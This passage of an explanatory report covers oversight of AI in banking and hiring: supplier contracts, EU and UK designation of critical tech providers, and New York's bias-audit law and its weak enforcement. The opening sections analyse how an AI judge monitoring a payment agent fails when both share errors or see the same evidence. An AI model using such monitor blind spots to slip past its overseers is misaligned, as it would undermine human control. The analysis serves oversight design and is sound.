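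Two systems can share errors because they learned from similar data, because one company built both, or because they are given the same evidence. If the agent misreads an invoice for S$1,840 as S$18,400 and writes the larger amount in the envelope, a judge that reads only the envelope cannot find the mistake, however capable it is. The bank should give the judge the original invoice, or use an ordinary program to compare the amount with the company's order.

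### How often language models share errors

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) presents a measure of how similar two language models are, based on the overlap in their mistakes. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike.

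*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and designs. Buying the judge from a different supplier therefore probably helps, but less than a bank might hope.

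The 60% can't go into the formula as *r*, because it counts only the questions that both models got wrong. Leaderboard questions also differ from invoices. But models overlap outside exams too. Later in 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, the models mostly gave versions of a river or a weaver. This is only indirect evidence about fraud checks, but it makes it harder to dismiss the leaderboard results as a quirk of multiple-choice tests.

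A bank can measure the correlation between the agent's misses and the judge's for its own systems. In a test environment, it could run 1,000 known fake invoices through the agent and the judge separately. If each misses 100 and both miss the same 55, the correlation is 0.5. Twenty fakes would be too few, because the bank would expect about one joint miss at that correlation and usually none if the misses were unrelated, and a single joint miss could easily be chance.

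The best way to reduce the correlation is to add a check that uses different information. The payments officer caught the fake timber invoice because she phoned the supplier, which neither system had done. Menon similarly advised firms not to run every big decision through one model, and to keep a person whose explicit job is to question the machine's assumptions.

### Who checks the monitoring software

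MAS's guidelines apply to every form of AI, so a bank that uses an AI judge should treat the judge as a system with its own risks and give it an inventory entry, an accountable person and regular tests. A bank could easily overlook this, because staff may think of the judge only as a control.

The checkpoint can also go offline. The bank can then either stop all the agent's payments, which might delay a company's wages, or let them through unchecked. The person accountable for the agent should decide in advance which to do. For most payments, it would be sensible to stop them and have staff handle the urgent ones.

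Internal auditors could test the checkpoint by applying the rules themselves to a sample of last month's payments from the log. That would show whether the software followed the rules, but not whether the rules were good. To assess the rules, the auditors would have to look at payments that passed every rule and still went wrong, many of which the bank would learn about only from customers.

*MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released an open-source reference version of SAFR. Outsiders can examine its code, which they usually can't do with a bank's controls, but they still can't see each bank's thresholds. If many banks copied the code, they would share any fault in it, so the correlation problem would extend from two systems in one bank to the whole industry.

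There is little evidence that this kind of monitoring works at scale. Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and others supplied use cases for the SAFR paper. But many banks are still running AI pilots in controlled environments, according to Bryan Keasberry of the compliance software company Fenergo, in The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*. A pilot with 500 payments might not include any fake invoices, so it might not show whether the monitoring would catch one.

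### Supervisors' own AI systems

Like banks, supervisors have reason to use AI because they receive far more information than their staff can read. The European Central Bank has tools that help its supervisors search documents and process the questionnaires of people applying for senior jobs at banks. In the UK, the FCA plans to use an AI agent on transaction reports, which it checks for insider dealing and other market abuse. Investment firms have to send it these records of trades, usually by the end of the next working day.

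If an AI agent wrongly flags a trader, staff at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) should investigate before anything happens to him. If they also get it wrong and the FCA decides to penalise him, he can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court that can reach its own decision, and he has a strong reason to do so.

If the FCA's agent misses an insider dealer, nobody is likely to complain, because the people who sold her their shares too cheaply don't know she cheated them. The trading firm's own monitoring software might have caught her, since firms must also look for market abuse. But if that software and the FCA's agent rely on similar language models, the FCA is more likely to miss the cases the firm missed, by the same arithmetic as for the fake invoices.

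The bodies that check the FCA aren't well placed to notice this. The Treasury Committee can question its executives, and the National Audit Office, which audits public bodies for Parliament, can examine how well the FCA works. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner investigates complaints about the FCA but can only make recommendations. The FCA voluntarily applies much of the senior managers regime to its own executives, so it could name one who answers for the agent, but no outside regulator would fine that person if the agent failed.

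The FCA could make these checks more effective by measuring what the agent misses. It could test the agent on trades from past insider dealing cases, but this would show only whether the agent can find the kind of abuse that people have already found. Staff could also investigate a random sample of trades that the agent did not flag. Insider dealing is probably rare, so most of these investigations would find nothing, and the FCA would have to justify their cost to the firms whose fees pay for them. Without them, the committee and the auditors could not tell whether an agent that finds little is missing most of the abuse or there is little to find.

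## Supervising the companies that supply AI to banks

Banks and supervisors that use AI agents usually buy them, or at least the language models inside them, from other companies. A bank has to answer to its supervisor for what a bought system does to customers, but the supplier usually answers only to the bank.

Suppose Ms Reid's bank bought its fraud agent from a software company with 80 employees. That company built the agent on a language model from an AI developer, which runs the model on a cloud company's computers. The bank has a contract only with the software company. When the developer updates its model, the agent becomes more likely to treat large payments from strangers as fraud. The bank sees only that freezes have gone up. Its supervisor can demand an explanation, but the bank may not have one, and the supervisor generally has no power to demand one from the developer.

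The Financial Stability Board found that internationally active banks often could not see what data suppliers had trained their models on, or how suppliers used the banks' own data.

Sometimes even the supplier does not fully understand how a model produces its answers. The Board's June draft describes a large insurer that chose a language model to help staff process claims, although the supplier admitted this. The insurer had the model draw on the insurer's documents and set out its reasoning, while recognising that the steps a model describes may differ from the ones it uses. It planned to give the system to only some claims staff, have a qualified person check the output before anyone used it, and send none of it directly to customers.

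In April 2026 the FCA published what it had learned from about 140 financial firms during 2025. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the regulator said it was a "challenge" for firms to assess whether their suppliers' AI activities fitted the firms' own approach to risk. A bank can face this problem even if it never set out to buy AI. For example, the company that scans its post might start using a language model to sort customers' complaints.

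The finding is believable, because firms have little reason to exaggerate a weakness to their regulator. It also fits the Bank and FCA survey, in which far fewer firms relied on deep technical understanding for bought systems than for their own. The FCA published the findings so that firms could improve, but it added no new expectations.

### What a bank can put in the contract

A contract can give a bank some powers over a supplier that the bank's supervisor lacks. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends terms that let a bank monitor and audit the supplier, obtain information, protect the bank's data, keep working through a disruption and end the arrangement.

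An audit right lets the bank, or an auditor it hires, examine the supplier's records and systems. At a cloud company, the auditor can check who has access to the bank's data and whether the backups work. At a model developer, the auditor can read test results, incident reports and the log of changes. The auditor might find the Tuesday update there, but probably wouldn't learn why the agent misjudged Ms Reid.

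Audits are expensive, so the Board suggests that banks share them where appropriate. If 40 banks each sent five people to the same supplier for two weeks, the audits would take 400 weeks of work. A shared team of ten spending four weeks there would take 40. The supplier would also find it harder to ignore 40 customers than one. But a shared team is unlikely to look at how each bank has set up its own agent, and if the team missed a problem, all 40 banks would miss it too.

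Some of the banks the Board studied require suppliers to tell them about changes. They also check suppliers' release notes for new AI features that the bank has not approved. In the example, notice would have to pass from the developer to the software company and then to the bank, so the bank should ask whether the software company's contract with the developer entitles it to notice.

In some jurisdictions, AI developers must disclose which uses they intend, restrict or prohibit. If a bank let an agent freeze accounts on its own despite the developer's published restrictions, it would struggle to blame the developer. The bank's contract with the software company can also state what the agent may do.

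A bank's exit plan can be to switch to another supplier or to do the work by hand, but both are difficult. Suppose its AI agent handles 1,089 alerts a month, and a clerk needs half an hour to investigate one from scratch. The bank would need about four full-time clerks, and it may have moved those people to other jobs when it bought the agent. A replacement agent would need its own tests, because the old agent's results are weak evidence of how a different model will behave. A bank that keeps a few thousand past alerts ready for testing could switch much faster.

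Suppliers can refuse the contract terms a bank wants, and a small bank has little bargaining power. EU law helps by making some terms compulsory. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit, as well as exit arrangements. Suppliers have to offer these terms to win this business from EU banks.

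### When the supplier won't disclose enough

Developers often publish model cards, which describe a model's data, intended uses, errors and limitations. The Financial Stability Board notes that these cards are generally not written for finance. A card may describe how a model was built but not how a bank can install it safely. Certificates can show that an outside auditor has examined how a supplier governs its AI, though their value depends on the auditor.

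If a bank still can't get enough information, the Board suggests "compensating controls", extra precautions that partly make up for what the bank doesn't know, though it calls them sub-optimal. The table shows how they apply to the fraud desk.

| What the supplier won't provide | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| Results of its own tests | Test the agent on past alerts before launch |
| Evidence that it works on serious cases | Start with cases where a mistake does little harm |
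| An account of how it reaches decisions | Require a clerk to approve every long freeze |
| Notice of changes | Rerun the same 500 alerts every Monday and compare the results |
| A promise that it works as described | Ask for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses |

The Monday test costs little to run and doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. If the agent normally freezes about 40 of the 500 test accounts and one week freezes 70, something has changed. The test can't show what changed, and it would miss a change that affected only a type of customer not included in the 500.

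An indemnity protects the bank less than it appears to. It might refund the compensation the bank pays to Ms Reid, but her rent payment would still have bounced and the bank would still have to answer to the FCA. A company with 80 employees might also be unable to pay the full amount.

The Board says a bank may decide not to use a system if no combination of controls reduces the risk to a level the bank accepts. Refusing is the bank's strongest option, but it gets harder when every competitor has bought the same product. According to DIGIT, the Board's final text in October added points on suppliers.

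### Why one bank can't fix concentration

Suppose 20 banks each rely on a technology supplier that fails one day in 1,000. If each bank has a different supplier and the failures are unrelated, two or more banks will be down on the same day about once every 15 years. If all 20 use the same supplier, they will all be down on the same day about once every three years.

Each bank loses the same number of days either way, so it could not tell the two cases apart from its own records. A bank that sensibly chose the most reliable supplier may have made the whole system more fragile, because the other 19 banks chose it for the same reason. Even a bank that avoided the popular supplier would struggle to exchange payments with the others on the day that supplier failed.

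Banks' exit plans can fail when many of them rely on the same backup supplier. If 20 banks name a backup that has room for only four new customers, each plan may pass when tested alone, but 16 will fail if all the banks need to switch at once.

A bank may also depend on one company without noticing. Its fraud agent, customer chatbot and software for reading loan documents could come from three suppliers that all use the same language model. The Financial Stability Board therefore suggests that banks record their exposure to the whole AI supply chain and ask suppliers how they would cope with severe shortages of hardware or energy. These steps can help a bank understand its own dependence, but they don't reveal other banks' dependence.

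Shared suppliers can spread mistakes as well as outages. If Ms Reid gives up on her bank and applies to another that uses the same model, the new bank may find her sale of the van suspicious too. A bank using a different model might judge the sale differently.

The Treasury Committee's January 2026 report named reliance on a few US technology firms as a risk to financial stability, according to *AI in financial services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW. Only an authority that can see many banks' contracts at once can measure this risk, and reducing it may require powers over the suppliers themselves.

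### The EU's oversight of 19 suppliers

DORA gives European authorities some of those powers. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that the EU's banking, securities and insurance authorities jointly designate "critical" technology suppliers. One of the three then becomes each supplier's Lead Overseer.

To decide which technology suppliers were critical, the European Supervisory Authorities began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers let them see how firms across the sector depended on the same suppliers, which no single bank could see. The authorities also considered how easily firms could replace each supplier, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list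 of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, along with data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms. No company on the list is mainly a language model developer.

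The Lead Overseer can demand documents, investigate the supplier and inspect its premises. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

The penalty doesn't apply if the supplier cooperates but rejects the overseer's advice. Suppose the overseer finds that a cloud company keeps a service and its backup in the same building, and recommends separating them. The company has 60 days to agree or explain its refusal. If the explanation is poor, the overseer can publicise the refusal, and national supervisors can warn the banks that use the service. As a last resort, the supervisors can order those banks to suspend the service or end their contracts.

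That threat is hard to carry out. If the supplier is critical because banks can't easily replace it, ordering them to stop using it could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent. Bad publicity and awkward questions from large customers probably have more influence on the supplier.

### The UK's first four designations

The UK's rules for "critical third parties" came into force on 1 January 2025 but apply to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers when the Treasury Committee reported a year later. The committee urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters.

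On 10 July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, each through a European or UK subsidiary. Oversight began three days later. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that more designations may follow and that the law does not limit their number.

| | EU | UK |
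|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European authorities | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice |
| First designations | 19, in November 2025 | 4, in July 2026 |
| Who oversees | One authority leads for each supplier | The Bank of England, its supervisory arm and the FCA, jointly |
| Main powers | Investigations, recommendations and penalties for not cooperating | Information gathering, assessments and binding rules for suppliers |

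The Treasury can designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The 80-person software company would almost certainly not qualify.

The July designations met the part of the committee's request about cloud companies. None of the four is mainly an AI developer, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to language models through their clouds. Whether the stricter rules cover those models depends partly on which services the Treasury classes as "material". The Treasury tells each supplier which of its services are material before designating it, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

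Even if a model is covered, the regulators mainly look at whether the service keeps working. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight covers only the resilience of services provided to UK financial firms, and that designation is not the same as authorisation. A model that runs without interruption but wrongly flags honest customers would probably raise no concern. For Ms Reid's agent, the regulators would oversee the cloud company, if it is one of the four, but not the developer or the software company.

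### Whether direct supervision is worth its cost

The best argument for direct supervision is that officials can do things individual banks can't. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA pointed out that the same suppliers serve thousands of firms. One team of officials can require a cloud company to explain how it would recover from a failure, whereas a thousand banks would each have to negotiate for that explanation. The officials can also see when 20 banks have chosen the same backup.

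Supervising these suppliers has costs, though, and some fall on banks' customers. Under DORA, designated suppliers pay fees to cover the expense of overseeing them, which they can recover through their prices. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are on both the UK and EU lists, so they may have to explain the same backup systems to both sets of officials. UK and EU authorities have signed an agreement to coordinate and share information, which should reduce the duplication.

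Banks might also check a supplier less carefully once they know that the Bank of England is supervising it. The regulators insist that firms remain responsible for their own suppliers, but a risk committee could still treat designation as approval of the supplier. The committee would be especially wrong to assume that a model is fair if officials had examined only its backups.

Industry groups have warned that detailed AI rules could be out of date before they are written. This objection applies less to rules on resilience, because the need for a working backup changes slowly, than to the list of suppliers. HM Treasury (2024) expected to take about six months to decide on each recommendation from the regulators, during which banks could move much of their work to a new model developer.

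Direct supervision looks worth the money for outages. Extending it to the quality of a model's decisions would be harder, because officials would have to judge language models that their own developers don't fully understand. Officials would also have to decide whether a fault came from the model or from how a bank used it. A narrower duty might give banks much of what they need. It could require a developer whose model serves many banks to warn them before changing it and to give them all the same test results. Banks would not have to negotiate those terms individually, but each would still have to test its own agent.

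In the UK, the decision to oversee a company also rests with a government department, the Treasury. Regulators worried about a developer have to persuade the Treasury to designate it, and the Treasury consults the developer before deciding. A government that wants investment from the same technology companies has some reason to go slowly. The minister responsible, Rachel Blake, wrote to the Treasury Committee about the first four designations, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). The committee could now ask whether the regulators have recommended any AI developers and, if so, why the Treasury has not designated them.

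## New York City's audit law and the problem of checking auditors

Direct supervision covers only a few very large suppliers. For other business AI, lawmakers who want an outside check usually turn to private auditors. An outside auditor can compare results for thousands of people, which no single customer can do, and, unlike an internal auditor, isn't employed by the organisation it examines. But that organisation, or the company that sold it the system, usually pays the auditor.

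The fullest test of this approach so far is in hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The law applies to banks that recruit in the city, and a hiring tool works much like a credit model because it turns an applicant's record into a score.

### Which employers need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or staff for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to one. The employer must publish a summary of the audit results before using the tool, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business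 days in advance. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

Suppose a bank in Manhattan uses software to score applicants for customer service jobs. The law covers the software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the bank uses the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's conclusion. If the score counts for 30% of an applicant's mark and the recruiter's rating for 40%, the bank needs no audit. But a recruiter who sees the score first may let it influence her rating, so the software could have more effect than its official weight suggests.

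### Who can be an independent auditor

The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Anyone who can exercise impartial judgement may audit a tool unless they helped to use, develop or distribute it. During the audit, they also can't work for the employer or the supplier, or have a significant financial interest in either.

An auditor could therefore accept a job with the supplier the week after finishing the audit. The rules also allow the supplier to commission the audit and share the results with all its customers. This saves each employer the cost of a separate audit, but it lets the company with the most to lose from a bad result choose the auditor. The employer remains legally responsible for making sure an audit has taken place.

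### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose the bank's software selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women for interview. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.18, so the impact ratio for women is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. A woman who applied is 60% as likely as a man to get an interview.

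Federal hiring guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a test known as the four-fifths rule. The software would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.8. If it treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 200.

The auditor must calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. Some of these groups are so small that their ratios are unreliable. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. Selecting one more Native American woman would raise the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do in this example, if the published summary explains why and gives the group's numbers. This exemption is statistically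 reasonable, but it makes the audit least useful to the smallest groups.

### What the law requires when the ratio is low

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The bank has to publish its 0.6 but can then keep using the software unchanged. In its official FAQ, published in June 2023, the city confirmed that the law requires no specific action whatever the results. One of the city's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, which an employer could publish and still comply with the law.

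Other laws do forbid discrimination, and the published ratio could help an applicant who sues. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to cover disparate impact expressly, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In such a case the bank would need specific evidence that the software was job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory method would work. By contrast, an executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority.

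The risk of a lawsuit gives the audit some force, but it also gives employers a reason to decide that they don't need one.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers had complied with the law. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

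These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some probably used no automated tool, and others may have used one and concluded that the law didn't cover it. Outsiders can't distinguish either group from employers that ignored the law, which is why Wright and colleagues called the situation "null compliance". To tell these groups apart, an inspector would have to see how each employer used its software.

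Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had more reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law didn't apply. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

Applicants have gained little from the law so far. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same project, job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

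### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review concluding that the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies published the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Some of these may not be actual violations, but the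 review also couldn't measure violations among the far larger number of companies that hadn't published an audit.

The department had a formal workbook for these reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had complied.

The department relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company's blog post. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

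Even a perfect helpline would have produced few complaints. To complain, a rejected applicant would have to know that software had scored her, that the law required an audit, and that the employer had no valid reason for not publishing one. Employers that break the law by not notifying applicants also make complaints less likely.

The penalties could be substantial if the department imposed them. A first violation costs up to $500, later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, and each day of use counts separately. Using an unaudited tool on 250 working days could therefore cost an employer up to $374,000. But if the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is at most $3,740, which could be less than the price of an audit.

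The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller found.

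DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement to follow. That may happen, but law firms that advise employers have some incentive to predict it. The department's refusal to look for unreported violations suggests that employers who publish nothing will still face little risk. The Comptroller can expose weak enforcement but can't make the department investigate.

New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees.

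### How an accurate audit can miss bias

An auditor can follow the city's rules exactly and still miss serious discrimination. One reason is that the rules allow the auditor to combine data from different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that employment standards already consider the effect on applicants for each position, whereas the city's example appears to merge all the data. Suppose the bank uses its software for two jobs:

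| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 30 of 50 (60%) | 54 of 150 (36%) | 0.6 |
| Software engineering | 30 of 150 (20%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 0.6 |
| Both jobs together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 1.0 |

Women are much less likely than men to be selected for either job, but the combined ratio is a perfect 1.0 because more women applied for the job that was easier to get. The bank could publish that ratio and comply with the law.

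An audit also may not reveal disparities when a tool only gives scores. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all applicants. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women are above it, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the bank interviews only the top 40 applicants, and 32 of them are men, then 16% of men and 4% of women get interviews. The ratio of interview rates is 0.25, but the law doesn't require the auditor to calculate it.

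Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that the required calculations also leave out age, disability and religion, although federal law forbids discrimination on all three. The audit counts people who haven't stated their sex or race only as a total, because the auditor isn't allowed to guess their group. The audit also doesn't test whether the software can identify good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually do well on the impact ratio, at least with large groups.

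These omissions have some justification, because a short list of calculations is cheap to carry out and outsiders can compare the results. The law sets the list as a minimum, so a conscientious auditor can do more, but an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for more.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) draws on audits that employers had already obtained under the law. It lists data reliability, the choice of metrics and the inclusion of demographic groups among the areas that need attention. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for a company that sells audit software, but they criticise the simple test that such software makes easy to run.

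### When the client chooses the auditor

The city's rules specify the calculations but leave much of the rest to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a paper by practising auditors, proposes audit criteria for the law. Without common criteria, an employer can choose between a strict auditor and a lenient one.

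Suppose the bank pays an auditor $20,000 a year. If the auditor tells the bank that combining the two jobs is misleading, the bank can hire someone else next year, and other clients may hear about it. By saying nothing, the auditor complies with the rules and keeps the work. Lenient auditors can therefore end up with more clients even if nobody acts dishonestly.

An employer might also be able to replace a bad result, because Local Law 144 requires it to publish only the most recent audit. A bank that received a ratio of 0.6 for the past year could commission another audit covering three years and publish that instead. The summary would have to describe the data but wouldn't have to mention the earlier audit.

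This problem is older than AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reviews audits in other fields and finds cases where auditors were compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them. Auditors also struggled to get access, and companies could use confidentiality agreements to keep bad findings secret.

### How financial auditors are inspected

Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms, approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that the SEC oversees. The board registers firms that audit companies listed in the US, sets auditing standards, and can fine or ban auditors.

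It also inspects their work, visiting the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors read the files behind selected audits and check whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. An auditor who wants to please a client therefore has to consider that an inspector may read the file.

Financial audits are sometimes unreliable even with inspection. About 46% of the audits that the board reviewed in 2023 had at least one serious gap in the evidence. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. The figure is available only because the board reads the audit files, and nobody can give a comparable one for bias audits.

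The inspectors can be compromised too. The inspections mattered enough to KPMG, another large accounting firm, that it tried to cheat. It obtained confidential information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and staff revised the files. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) examined the same gap among AI auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found no widely used standards for AI audits, so it was hard to verify a company's claim that its system had been audited. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings so that others could review them, and formal evaluation of the auditors, possibly with accreditation.

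Many of the people surveyed would earn more if the law required audits, so their support for mandatory audits is weak evidence. Their accounts of missing standards are more convincing, since an industry gains little by admitting that customers can't judge its work. New York City began enforcing its law the following year. The law requires audits and published summaries, but it doesn't require anyone to evaluate the auditors.

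### California's register of AI auditors

California has taken up part of that recommendation. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside audits and assessments of AI, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit that assesses an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must register first.

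The act regulates the auditors that companies use to show compliance with other state laws, but it doesn't require any company to have an audit. An auditor must describe its methods, follow recognised standards where they exist and keep its evidence for ten years. Its report must list the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the access it received. That would help with a weakness in New York, where people who read the summary may not know what the auditor was unable to check.

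| | New York bias audits | California, from 2029 | Accounts of US listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of auditors | None | Required | Required |
| Who pays | Employer or supplier | Client | Client |
| Routine inspection of auditors | None | None | At least every three years |
| What the public sees | Summary of results | Nothing required by this act | Auditor's opinion |

The independence rules are more detailed than New York's. An auditor can't assess a system it helped to build, or assign anyone who worked on that system for the client in the previous 12 months. Staff can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the final act doesn't include that ban. Staff can therefore apply to the client as soon as the audit ends, and that prospect might influence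 what they write in the report.

The act's biggest gap is that it doesn't provide for officials to routinely examine a sample of audits. The state may investigate an auditor after it receives a report of misconduct, and can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. The best source of complaints is probably the auditor's own staff, because the audit report goes to the client, who may be happy with a lenient one. The act sensibly protects staff who speak out, but Local Law 144 shows how little a regulator can learn if it waits for complaints.

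Registration could still make inspection easier to add later, because the state would know who the auditors were and the auditors would have ten years of records. Until then, a company might present registration as a mark of quality. The state must publish a statement that it doesn't endorse registered auditors, but a customer may see only the registration number in an advertisement.

### Audits for developers and notices for employers in Illinois

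Illinois has separate laws for employers and AI developers, and its employer law requires notices rather than audits. Since January 2026, it has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions and required them to tell staff when they use AI in those decisions. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), draft rules would require the notice to name the tool and its supplier and explain its purpose. Connecticut's law, whose rules on hiring tools start in October 2027, also relies on notices, although courts there can consider evidence that an employer tested for bias.

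Neither state copied New York's audit requirement, even though Connecticut's law partly drew on Local Law 144. Notices are cheaper than audits, but they leave applicants to find patterns that are visible only in everyone's results.

Illinois's SB 315 places an audit duty on large AI developers, which puts the check closer to the people who understand the model. New York places the duty on the employer, which may have little idea how its software works. A developer's audit could also help a bank that can't get answers from the company whose language model its supplier uses.

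But a developer's auditor can't know how every customer will use the model. The auditor might find that the model handles sensitive information safely without learning that a particular bank's hiring software ranks women too low, or that its fraud agent freezes too many accounts. As in New York, the audit's value also depends on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

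### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Companies can also volunteer for an audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including responsibilities, risk assessments, effects on people, dealings with suppliers and the correction of failures. The organisation hires a certification body to audit these arrangements and, if it passes, receives a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks.

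National accreditation bodies can examine the certifiers, partly by watching their auditors at work, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management. This oversight is closer to financial auditing than anything in Local Law 144 or California's act. But accreditation is optional, so a bank that receives a certificate from a supplier should check that the certifier is accredited. Even when it is, the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

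A certificate also covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular system makes good decisions. If the company that sold Ms Reid's bank its fraud agent has a certificate, that is evidence that the company assesses the harm its products could do and assigns someone to deal with it. But the company could have recorded that about eleven in twelve flagged customers were innocent, judged this acceptable and kept its certificate. The bank should also check the certificate's scope, because it might cover the company's document software but not the fraud agent.

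A New York bias audit has the opposite weakness, since it measures results but doesn't examine whether anyone is responsible for improving them. The bank could ask its supplier for both kinds of evidence and have its own staff rerun a sample of the auditor's calculations on the original data. The rerun would catch careless mistakes but not a bad method that the auditor had followed correctly.

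## Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and the limits of adopting AI for efficiency

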